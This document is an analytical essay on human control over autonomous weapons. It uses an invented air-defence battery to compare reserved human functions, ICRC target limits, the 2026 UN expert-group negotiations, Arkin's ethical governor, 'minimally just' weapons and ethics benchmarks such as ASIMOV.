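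Such monitoring requires staff and a decision to do it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage it. In 2023 the division that teaches staff about those guidelines had permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

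## Rules that reserve functions for people

Some people hold, on ethical grounds, that a machine should never decide to kill, even if thousands of trials show that it makes fewer mistakes than any crew. They want a rule that reserves certain functions for people. For the battery, such a rule might let only a person decide to attack an aircraft with people aboard.

### Why some functions might belong to people

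The argument from dignity concerns the person who is killed. Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, made a well-known version of it in 2013. He feared that leaving the decision to a machine would remove a moment when a person might hold back. On this view, even a soldier who is a lawful target is entitled to have a person consider whether he should die, and a weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile cannot provide that consideration, however accurate it is.

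An artillery crew 20 kilometres away also knows nothing about the individual soldiers its shells will kill, and few people think that artillery offends dignity in a way that rifles do not. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody chose where and when to fire the shells, but a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon in a small area for a few minutes also chooses the place and time, if less exactly. The argument also has little force when the target is a missile, because nobody is aboard.

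The argument from moral agency concerns the person who kills. Thomas Nash, then director of the British group Article 36, told a UN meeting in 2014 that human control could require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks", as *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* records. The law permits many attacks that it does not require, so an officer may spare a column of exhausted, retreating conscripts even though she could lawfully fire on them. Software would spare them only if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

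The third argument, from accountability, is that a person must make the decision so that someone can answer for it, which would close the responsibility gap. This argument is the least absolute of the three, because it depends on there being no other way to make someone answer for every attack. If a state found one, such as holding the official who accepted the weapon liable, the argument would no longer support requiring a person to make the decision.

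Amoroso and Tamburrini turn these concerns into three roles for the human. As a fail-safe, the person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person makes it legally possible to hold someone responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that no artificial agent makes decisions about human life, bodily integrity and property. Better software could in principle take over the first role. The second requires a person, though perhaps one far from the battery, and the third requires a person who actually makes the decision. An operator who approves nearly every flag does not properly fill any of the three roles.

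They would require strict control over weapons by default and allow looser control only for agreed exceptions, such as defences against incoming projectiles.

### Article 36's four elements and ICRAC's five levels

Article 36's head, Richard Moyes, worked out a fuller definition of meaningful human control with the political scientist Heather Roff in 2016. Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the briefing paper they wrote for diplomats, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt without understanding the situation is not in control. They then name four elements of control:

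1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
3. A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. People are accountable to a certain standard, including those in the organisations that produced the weapon.

Most of this list consists of performance requirements. The first two elements resemble the capability statement for the battery's classifier and the demand for a usable display. Only the third and fourth reserve functions for people, because a person has to start the process and people have to answer for it. But Roff and Moyes accept that some systems work faster than people can, and under the third element they allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds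 to days. They are stricter in requiring control over each attack, as the law of war defines that term.

ICRAC's guidelines, by Sharkey, are stricter. They grade five ways of sharing the work, which correspond to the battery roughly as follows:

| Level | Who does what | At the battery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack | The operator identifies each aircraft himself | Ideal |
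| 2 | The computer offers several targets and a person chooses | The classifier lists suspicious tracks | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person approves it | Review mode | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The computer attacks unless a person objects in a short time | Automatic mode with a veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The computer selects and attacks without anyone | Automatic mode with nobody watching | Unacceptable |

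Sharkey bases these verdicts on the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. Automatic reasoning leads people to suppress doubt, invent causes, favour their existing beliefs and ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may quickly conclude that they are loading rifles, or may think a man is hostile when he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberate reasoning can correct such mistakes, but stress and hurry disrupt it.

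These are claims about how well people perform, so better evidence could change the verdicts on levels 3 and 4. If a new display led operators to reject nearly all false flags in review mode, the case against level 3 would largely fail. Sharkey rejects level 5, however, because the weapon selects targets and applies force autonomously, without citing an error rate.

*A Meaningful Floor* compares both definitions with one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That definition has three components: informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; enough information to ensure that the action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training. It doesn't require a person to decide on each target. A commander who switches on automatic mode after studying the air traffic could satisfy it, but she wouldn't meet ICRAC's conditions, which include full awareness of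 the target area when a specific attack begins.

### The Red Cross's limits on targets

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add two rules to their draft that would restrict what autonomous weapons may attack. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

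The first rule in effect reserves the choice of every human target for people. The ICRC's reasons for it are mainly practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor-triggered weapon would probably violate that standard.

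The second rule deals with objects whose status can change. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its ordinary route. A weapon instructed in the morning to attack the bus could destroy it in the afternoon, when it is full of commuters. The risk is much lower with a tank, which is military by nature. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026.

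The battery could comply with both rules in automatic mode if it fired only at missiles and military drones. A civilian drone carrying a grenade is a harder case, since it might count as a military target only because of how it is used. The classifier would still have to tell missiles from airliners, because restricting the permitted targets doesn't improve the weapon's ability to recognise them.

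### Whether the law of war requires human control

A new rule would be less necessary if the law of war already reserved some functions for people. The duty of precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 repeats that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Some scholars infer that a person must make the judgements behind each attack. *A Meaningful Floor* reports that wide support for human control has led some to conclude that customary law already requires it of every state.

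The opposing view is that the law requires attacks to be lawful but does not prescribe a method for achieving this. In September 2026, Russia told other states that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of control. Türkiye also stated for the record that the words "control and human judgment" create no standard beyond existing law, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September.

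Both sides overstate their case. The law requires precautions as well as lawful results, so an attacker who took none has broken it even if by luck he hit nobody. People therefore have to verify targets and weigh civilian harm at some point. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not say that they must do so seconds before the shot, and states have long used mines and homing missiles whose users cannot see the final target. The law requires human judgement, but it is much less clear that it requires a person to approve each engagement. The claim that customary law requires human control is also weak, because states do not agree on what such control obliges them to do.

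In *A Meaningful Floor*, Rebecca Crootof argues that human control can usefully add to the existing rules but must never weaken them. Her example is cyber defence, where attacks arrive so fast that requiring a person to approve every response would be dangerous. If a requirement of human control led to more civilian deaths at the battery, she would presumably put protecting civilians first. Someone who believes in an ethical constraint would not do so, or at least not automatically.

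### Control through limits set in advance

Wood thinks that limits set in advance can replace supervision. He argues that requiring human control over "individual attacks" is in effect a ban, because it would outlaw defences that shoot down missiles and rockets too quickly for anyone to take part. It could also prohibit a bomb that scatters smaller warheads, if each warhead's strike counted as an attack. He points out that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted operation.

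The dispute over Article 36's definition, which also uses the legal term, is mainly about this last point. If the attack is one interceptor hitting one track, automatic mode fails the definition. If the whole four-minute defence of the port is a single attack, the commander may control it by deciding when it starts, where it takes place and what the battery may shoot at. The "ban in disguise" charge is therefore fair against the narrow reading of the definition but much less fair against the wide one.

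Wood's alternative uses several layers of limits. Some come from the hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away. Commanders also limit where and when the weapon operates. They can set the targeting rules too, for example by requiring matching readings from several sensors or by loading a list of markings that identify what the weapon must never attack.

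Wood illustrates this with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home. Adding a camera could make it safer to use where both tanks and bulldozers are present. Following the philosopher Sean Welsh, Wood says that people then control the "policy loop", in which they write the rules, even though the machine alone runs the "firing loop".

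Wood criticises Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's theory of control, which sets two conditions for control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, which they call tracking, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding of it. They concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. Wood replies that no weapon tracks reasons. A soldier controls the grenade he throws, even though it does not respond when a child walks into the room.

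His reply works if tracking is required only of the weapon, but less well if it is required of the whole team. A team can respond to new reasons, for example by changing the firing area when a storm diverts airliners. If nobody can reach the battery after activation, the team can't make such changes, so the limits must allow for every relevant change in advance. This is feasible for a few minutes over open sea but much less feasible against people, who can surrender with a gesture, and in that case the ICRC has the better argument.

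Wood also applies the worry about moral agency to software that only gives advice. A commander who sets limits for a weapon has to think about the whole engagement, so the weapon extends her will. An analyst who accepts a computer's recommendations may stop deciding and "offload" his will, even though a person approves every strike. The contrast is useful, but it depends more on people's habits than on the type of machine, since a commander who switches on automatic mode every evening with yesterday's settings is also offloading her will.

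Wood adds that he does not intend his case for control as an argument for using such weapons. He would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could no longer foresee what the limits allow.

### Whether the five requirements are neutral

Canellas and Haga claimed that the five requirements can be used under either a ban or permission. They are clearly right in one sense, because designers can treat a function reserved for people as fixed and test the remaining allocations.

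A reserved function needs these tests as much as any other, because it fails if the person cannot perform it. A law could give the commander the final decision on every track, but with eight confirmed tracks and too little time to consider them, she could not properly make those decisions. Roff and Moyes make the same point about human control in their second premise, that a person who presses a button without understanding does not exercise it. People who want to reserve functions therefore have a strong reason to insist on tests of workload and teamwork.

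The claim is harder to defend if "neutral" means free of moral assumptions. Someone has to choose the team's goal before anyone can measure its performance, and Canellas and Haga chose compliance with the law of war. That is a moral choice, even if a widely shared one. By that standard, a lawful killing is a success regardless of who or what decided on it, which people who make the dignity argument deny.

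Designers also cannot simply add dignity to the list of measures. They could record how many seconds a person spent on each decision, but the dignity argument does not imply that 20 seconds of attention show a victim twice as much respect as 10. They could write "a person decides" into the goal, but then every allocation without a person would fail by definition. The requirement for a person would follow from the moral rule, and the measurements would only show whether the person could carry it out.

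Unless a rule reserves a function for people, any allocation that meets the requirements is acceptable, so opponents of machine decisions must first win a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the opposite default, with strict human control unless states agree on an exception. Engineers applying the same five tests could field different weapons depending on which default they follow.

The first requirement leaves the weighing of civilian lives against military advantage to the commander, because nobody can yet test how well software does it. This reservation would lapse if someone invented a convincing test, but an ethical constraint would still apply.

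### Both approaches with 40 seconds to decide

In the case of the fast missile, the crew has 40 seconds but needs at least 45 to review even one track properly (both figures are invented). A rule that a person must properly approve every attack therefore forbids the battery from firing, and the missile may hit the barracks.

The armed force could instead keep the rule and shorten the review. The other steps take 25 seconds, leaving 15 for review. If 12 tracks appear at once and four operators share them, each operator has five seconds per track instead of 20. The log would still list 12 human approvals, but the operators would not have had time for a real review.

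A performance test might permit automatic fire for only a few minutes, and only at tracks at least twice as fast as any airliner, if trials showed that fire limited in this way stopped the missiles and spared civil aircraft. Sharkey would reject it as level 4 or 5. Many others who want to reserve functions for people could accept it, because the targets are objects. The ICRC's two proposed rules would allow it, and it resembles the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini make for incoming projectiles.

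The track might instead be a hostile bomber with a crew of two, correctly identified by the classifier. If identification is equally reliable, the performance test gives the same result as before. The ICRC's proposal would probably allow the attack too, since the target profile describes an aircraft. But two people would die without anyone having considered their case, so a consistent defender of dignity would have to object, even if holding fire let the bomber reach the barracks. The commander could reply that she considered their case beforehand, when she authorised fire on hostile aircraft. Whether a decision about a class of people is enough is a moral question that testing the battery cannot settle.

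### What the expert group agreed

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, now 128, have discussed rules that reserve functions for people since 2014. They decide by consensus, and at their 2021 review conference a majority wanted to negotiate a treaty but could not get everyone to agree. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the failure. In 2023 states gave their expert group the more modest task of drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

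The group finished in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements it produced for the United Nations preparatory meeting. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the law of war applies and set out prohibitions. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, along with measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

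The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that it does not cover a weapon when the attackers have picked a specific group of targets, such as one formation. It does cover a weapon that selects its own targets within a class. The battery would probably be covered even in review mode, because it could switch to automatic fire at any time.

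Reaching agreement required deletions. The day before, the chair had removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations thought that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made late changes, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters.

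The December 2025 draft, which states later cut and reworded, mixes performance requirements with reserved functions:

| Element | Status | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects | December 2025 draft | Performance requirement |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | December 2025 draft | Performance requirement, since it serves to keep effects predictable |
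| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | December 2025 draft | Performance requirement; a person or a machine may do it |
| Clear displays, training and steps against automation bias | December 2025 draft | Performance requirement |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | December 2025 draft | Reserves a function |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | December 2025 draft; later dropped, according to France | Reserves a function |
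| States and individuals stay accountable | December 2025 draft; accountability measures agreed in September 2026 | Reserves responsibility |
| Control and human judgement to ensure compliance | Agreed in September 2026 | Disputed |
| No weapons that target people | ICRC proposal of August 2026 | Reserves the choice of human targets |
| Only objects that are military by nature | ICRC proposal of August 2026 | Fixed limit that serves performance |

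The disputed element is the most important one. It refers to a human contribution, which sounds like a reserved function, but the stated purpose of that contribution is compliance with the law, so a state could argue that careful limits set in advance are enough. Italy said that people exercise this control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye denied that it means constant direct control. Austria, which joined the same consensus, insisted that humans must always remain in control. The wording is therefore closer to a performance requirement than to a reserved function, and the loss of the ethical considerations, which Panama regretted, brings it closer still.

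Crootof would probably see some merit in this vagueness. She notes that states often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and work out its content later. But the vagueness is little help to the battery's designers, who cannot tell whether automatic mode would comply.

### The November review conference

The expert group left it to the review conference in November 2026 to endorse the elements and decide what to do next. Support for a treaty had grown. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had counted 40 countries calling for new law. By August 2026 more than 70 said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed negotiations.

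The positions states took in September already pointed to a compromise. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding parts. France could accept negotiations but put consensus first. India preferred further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States praised the text on human judgement and asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. China asked only for a mandate everyone could accept.

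At UN talks, states gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries supported quick binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

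Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity. The mandate emphasizes applying existing law, which suits states that see human control as a means of compliance. States that want to reserve functions for people for moral reasons will have to persuade every other party or take the question to the General Assembly. A single state cannot block a vote there, but the most heavily armed states could stay out of any treaty that followed.

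## Rules built into the machine

An ethical constraint can also be built into the weapon's software, which then blocks certain attacks whether a person or a machine ordered them. Unlike a rule that reserves a function for people, this kind of constraint does not limit who may decide. In the battery, it could stop the launch computer from firing at anything inside the civil air route.

### Arkin's ethical governor

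The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed with US Army funding. They borrowed the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Every lethal action has to pass through it:

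1. The control software proposes an attack. The governor considers it only if people have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor turns data from sensors, orders and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire and can try to get a better look.
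4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when to fire). A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack.
5. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, the robot holds fire.
6. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.
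7. It lets the attack go ahead, or tells the commander which rule blocked it.

Programmers write each rule as a logical condition. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The fifth step is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) calls for an obligation as well as permission, so that someone has to state in advance what the robot should attack. This makes it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible.

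### What the prototype did

Arkin's group built a prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. They set a simulated drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. The fighters were inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported why.

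In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood among a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. It determined how much harm was acceptable from a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm. The table's values, which were hypothetical, allowed no civilian harm at the lowest level of importance and even severe harm at the highest.

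These scenarios show that the logic works when the computer has the right facts. They did not test whether a drone could tell fighters from other mourners. The cemetery result also depends on the programmers' decision to class the cemetery as a cultural landmark. That reading of the law is debatable, because the law does not forbid every attack on soldiers in a cemetery.

### Accepting responsibility and overriding the governor

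Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and training. It shows him each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and he must accept the obligations one by one. It then shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and he types his name to accept responsibility for the mission. The people who wrote the rules and those who translated them into code also bear responsibility, which helps fill the blank entries for design work in the function allocation form.

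During the mission, the operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

final permission to fire = governor's permission XOR operator's override

XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The operator can stop an attack immediately without a second person. If the governor has blocked an attack, the operator must read and tick off each rule it would break, and then two people must send separate coded messages to allow it. The system records the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues do not generally recommend such overrides and suggest that designers might be wise to leave them out.

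If the governor withdraws its permission to fire just as the operator overrides the governor to stop the attack, the two changes cancel out and the formula still permits firing. The two-person rule should prevent this, but a separate control that can only stop an attack would be safer.

To test the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user planning two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other re-enacted a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the test could not show whether real operators would obey the law more often after reading them. An operator who has ticked the same boxes on 50 missions may hardly read the rules beside them. He may also have signed for rules that depend on sensor data he cannot check, which puts him back in the double bind between authority and responsibility.

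Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the messages to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

### Withdrawing weapons after a mistake

Another component, the ethical adaptor, responds when an attack does more harm than the robot forecast. In one simulation, an uncrewed helicopter dropped a guided bomb after forecasting no civilian harm, and ground forces then reported two civilian deaths. The adaptor responds to such errors by raising a number that the designers call guilt, although they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it cannot fire at all until people have reviewed what happened.

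This kind of automatic cut-off makes sense for the battery, which could leave automatic mode after its first attack on a harmless aircraft. But in Arkin and colleagues' version, the same deaths add less guilt when the mission is more important. That is hard to justify, because a wrong forecast is equally strong evidence of a faulty weapon however important the mission is.

### A weapon that can only refuse

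In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) call Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at a "maximally just" machine but consider it too ambitious. They propose a "minimally just" weapon with far fewer rules. People would choose the target as they do now, and the weapon would abort the attack if it detected something protected that they had not expected, such as a Red Cross symbol, a school on a stored list or a signal of surrender. It would not weigh civilian harm or decide that an attack was required.

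This takes far less interpretation than a full governor, and Galliott and Scholz believe existing technology could do it. A bomb that can only abort an attack also cannot start a wrongful one. In air defence, however, holding fire can also lead to deaths, because the missile that the battery should have stopped may hit the base.

Galliott and Scholz limit the weapon's refusals to unexpected objects, partly because an enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Planners who knew of the trick could mark the symbol as expected. But the same provision means that the weapon would not stop an attack on a protected target that planners had knowingly and wrongly approved. A list of protected sites would have saved the Chinese embassy in Belgrade only if it had given the embassy's correct location.

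An enemy could also alter a protected symbol so that the weapon fails to recognise it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks resembling wear made software read every stop sign as a 45-mph speed sign, though the researchers had cropped the pictures by hand. A second team used software that first had to find the sign in the scene, and it read the altered signs correctly every time. This result is encouraging, but Galliott and Scholz accept that the question needs more research. They want the code and test images to be public so that everyone can improve them, but this would also let an enemy practise against them.

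Athena AI, an Australian tool, leaves the decision not to fire to a person. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), it identifies people and objects that must not be targeted and is meant to reduce the operator's workload. The danger is that the operator may take a missing mark as clearance to fire, for example if the tool marks three ambulances but misses a fourth.

### Rules need facts

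A rule against attacking the wounded is useless if the weapon cannot detect that a person is wounded. Arkin and colleagues admit that their work assumes accurate identification, which was not yet possible in most situations when they wrote. They expect machines to identify targets better than people eventually, because machines can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and combine views from many places. Arkin also points out that robots already beat people at chess, and suggests that they could treat people more humanely in battle than people treat one another.

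The chess comparison is weak because both chess players can see every piece. More sensors help only if one of them records the fact that matters, and no sensor directly records whether a man lying beside a truck intends to surrender. Today's failures are a good reason not to field a weapon that depends on Arkin's claim being true, though they don't refute the claim, which is a prediction about future machines.

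Some rules depend only on facts that machines measure well. For example, the battery's radar can easily detect whether a track is inside the civil air route. But if a storm diverts the airliners from that route, the rule won't protect them, even though the software enforces it perfectly.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a more abstract objection. It imagines drones that must stop a convoy by deadly force if, and only if, the program driving the convoy is malicious. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind about other programs, so a drone must sometimes choose wrongly even when it has all the information. The proof is a fair objection to promises of a perfectly ethical machine, but it doesn't show how often such cases would arise or that people would do better in them. A governor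 could also refuse to allow force whenever it could not reach an answer, though this would let some malicious convoys through.

### Proportionality and moral judgement

Nobody has a convincing test of whether software can weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and the governor does not avoid this problem. Whoever fills in its table makes the comparison, and therefore the moral judgement, in advance. That person has to decide, for instance, whether destroying a medium-sized convoy is worth two civilian lives, without knowing which convoy it will be or what that day's battle will depend on.

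*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a more flexible method, in which the weapon simulates many scenarios, calculates how much weight to give to proportionality and to protecting its own side, and then decides whether to fire. But the paper's example assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both. It therefore leaves open how to obtain the scores, which is at least as hard as combining them.

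Even a governor that always applied the law correctly would leave no room for a soldier's choice to spare a lawful target. According to an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, that choice has value even when it comes from confusion or a whim. The essay cites the philosopher Michael Walzer's accounts of soldiers who could lawfully shoot an enemy but found him, for example, naked.

Arkin and colleagues reply that the law of war already contains a good deal of compassion, for civilians and the wounded among others, so a robot that strictly obeys it shows compassion too. This answers the charge that such a robot would be ruthless towards protected people, but not the essay's argument, which is about lawful targets. The fifth step of Arkin's governor sharpens this contrast, because it gives the robot no grounds to refrain from attacking once the rules of engagement require an attack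 and nothing prohibits it.

Arkin's better argument is that fear often leads people to kill civilians in what they believe is self-defence, while a robot has no need to protect itself at the cost of civilian lives. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was coming at them. A battery without a crew could have waited for more evidence, but only if losing it would not have exposed other people to attack.

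Doubt might also make a machine more careful. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that for a machine, doubt is more like probability. The machine would have to consider what else it could have done, and she warned that the computation grows very quickly.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA, which also ran the trials with robot swarms, is trying to measure how well machines handle such situations. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes the agency's ASIMOV programme, which aims to give weapons testers a common language for describing how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a system can act ethically in it. Research teams are to build simulations that vary a scenario and gradually make it harder. The programme is developing benchmarks, not weapons or weapon software, according to Military & Aerospace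 Electronics' *Wanted*.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven ASIMOV contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a 24-month programme in two phases and compares the intended scale to Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to grade how mature a technology is. DARPA has published mostly aims and awards for ASIMOV, and there seems to be no public ASIMOV score for an actual weapon.

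*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark with a similar purpose, shows what such scores might look like. It tested a simulated drone in 215 combinations of sunlight, rain, fog and altitude, grouped into 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The drone classified objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it scored poorly when it had to avoid marking targets near civilian bystanders, even at low levels of difficulty, and *REBAR* concludes that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

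An overall score could easily have hidden this useful warning. But the levels mainly describe how hard it is to see, because they depend on light, weather and altitude. The lowest difficulty rating among these factors sets the level for the whole combination. If the drone endangers bystanders in clear weather, the scale leaves out much of what makes the decision ethically difficult.

### The governor as a member of the team

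The five performance requirements apply to a governor as they do to any other agent with a function. The battery's form would need a new row for checking each launch against the rules, with the governor in the authority column and, perhaps, the official who approved the rules in the responsibility column.

The software that applies the built-in rules needs a capability statement with two error rates: how often it permits a launch it should block, and how often it blocks one it should permit. It has to finish checking all the tracks in a raid in time, including any search for the least harmful way to attack. Testers need as many trials to prove that it rarely fails as they would for the classifier.

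A governor also gives the crew more to coordinate. Each time it blocks a shot, someone must read the message during a raid, and the crew must know whether the block is final. Suppose a missile flying at 600 metres a second crosses an air route six kilometres wide (invented figures). The governor would block firing for ten seconds and then allow it. An operator who had moved on to another track could miss the change. Getting a second person to confirm an override might take longer than waiting, and with 40 seconds in all, the crew would hardly have time for either.

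The rules also need maintenance. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to an identified legal person and checking each of its acts against the law in force at that moment. Automatic updates would help when a rule changes, but someone would still have to test the new rule with the battery's sensors and crew.

### Blocking the air route

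A rule that blocks every launch at a track inside the civil air route shows what a built-in rule can achieve and what it costs. On the invented figures used earlier, the classifier correctly flags 9.5 hostile tracks out of 1,000 and wrongly flags 19.8 harmless ones. Suppose that 15 of the false flags and one of the correct ones lie inside the route. The hostile share of the flags that remain is

(9.5 − 1) / ((9.5 − 1) + (19.8 − 15)) = 8.5 / 13.3 ≈ 64%

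The share doubles from 32%, and the battery attacks 15 fewer harmless aircraft, but the number of threats it misses rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

In review mode, the result also depends on how the operator responds to the rule. The table uses the careful and careless reviewers from before, and assumes that they are equally accurate inside and outside the route:

| | Hostile tracks attacked | Harmless tracks attacked | Hostile share | Hostile tracks missed |
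|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no review | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% | 0.5 |
| Rule alone | 8.5 | 4.8 | 64% | 1.5 |
| Careful reviewer alone | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% | 1.0 |
| Rule and careful reviewer | 8.1 | 1.0 | 89% | 1.9 |
| Rule and careless reviewer | 8.4 | 4.3 | 66% | 1.6 |

The rule works best with a careful reviewer. If he becomes careless because he expects the software to catch his mistakes, the team attacks slightly more harmless aircraft than he would have without the rule, and it also misses more missiles. Testing the governor alone would not reveal this.

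The figures would also change if the enemy learned of the rule. If five of the 9.5 correctly flagged threats came along the air route, the rule alone would leave 4.5 hostile and 4.8 harmless tracks. The hostile share would fall to 48%, and the battery would miss 5.5 threats out of ten.

Whether the original exchange is acceptable depends partly on facts missing from the table. The extra missile might land in the harbour or hit a barracks, and a harmless track might be a full airliner or a small drone. But two officers who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about the rule.

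One officer might want the fewest deaths, whoever causes them. She would keep the rule on these figures, since only one in 16 flags inside the route is correct, but she would drop it if better software or a change in enemy tactics meant that it led to more deaths than it prevented. The other might hold that soldiers have accepted a risk that airline passengers have not, and that shooting down an airliner is worse than failing to stop a missile. He could keep the rule even if it led to more deaths overall. The law of war sets no acceptable error rate, so it does not settle their disagreement either.
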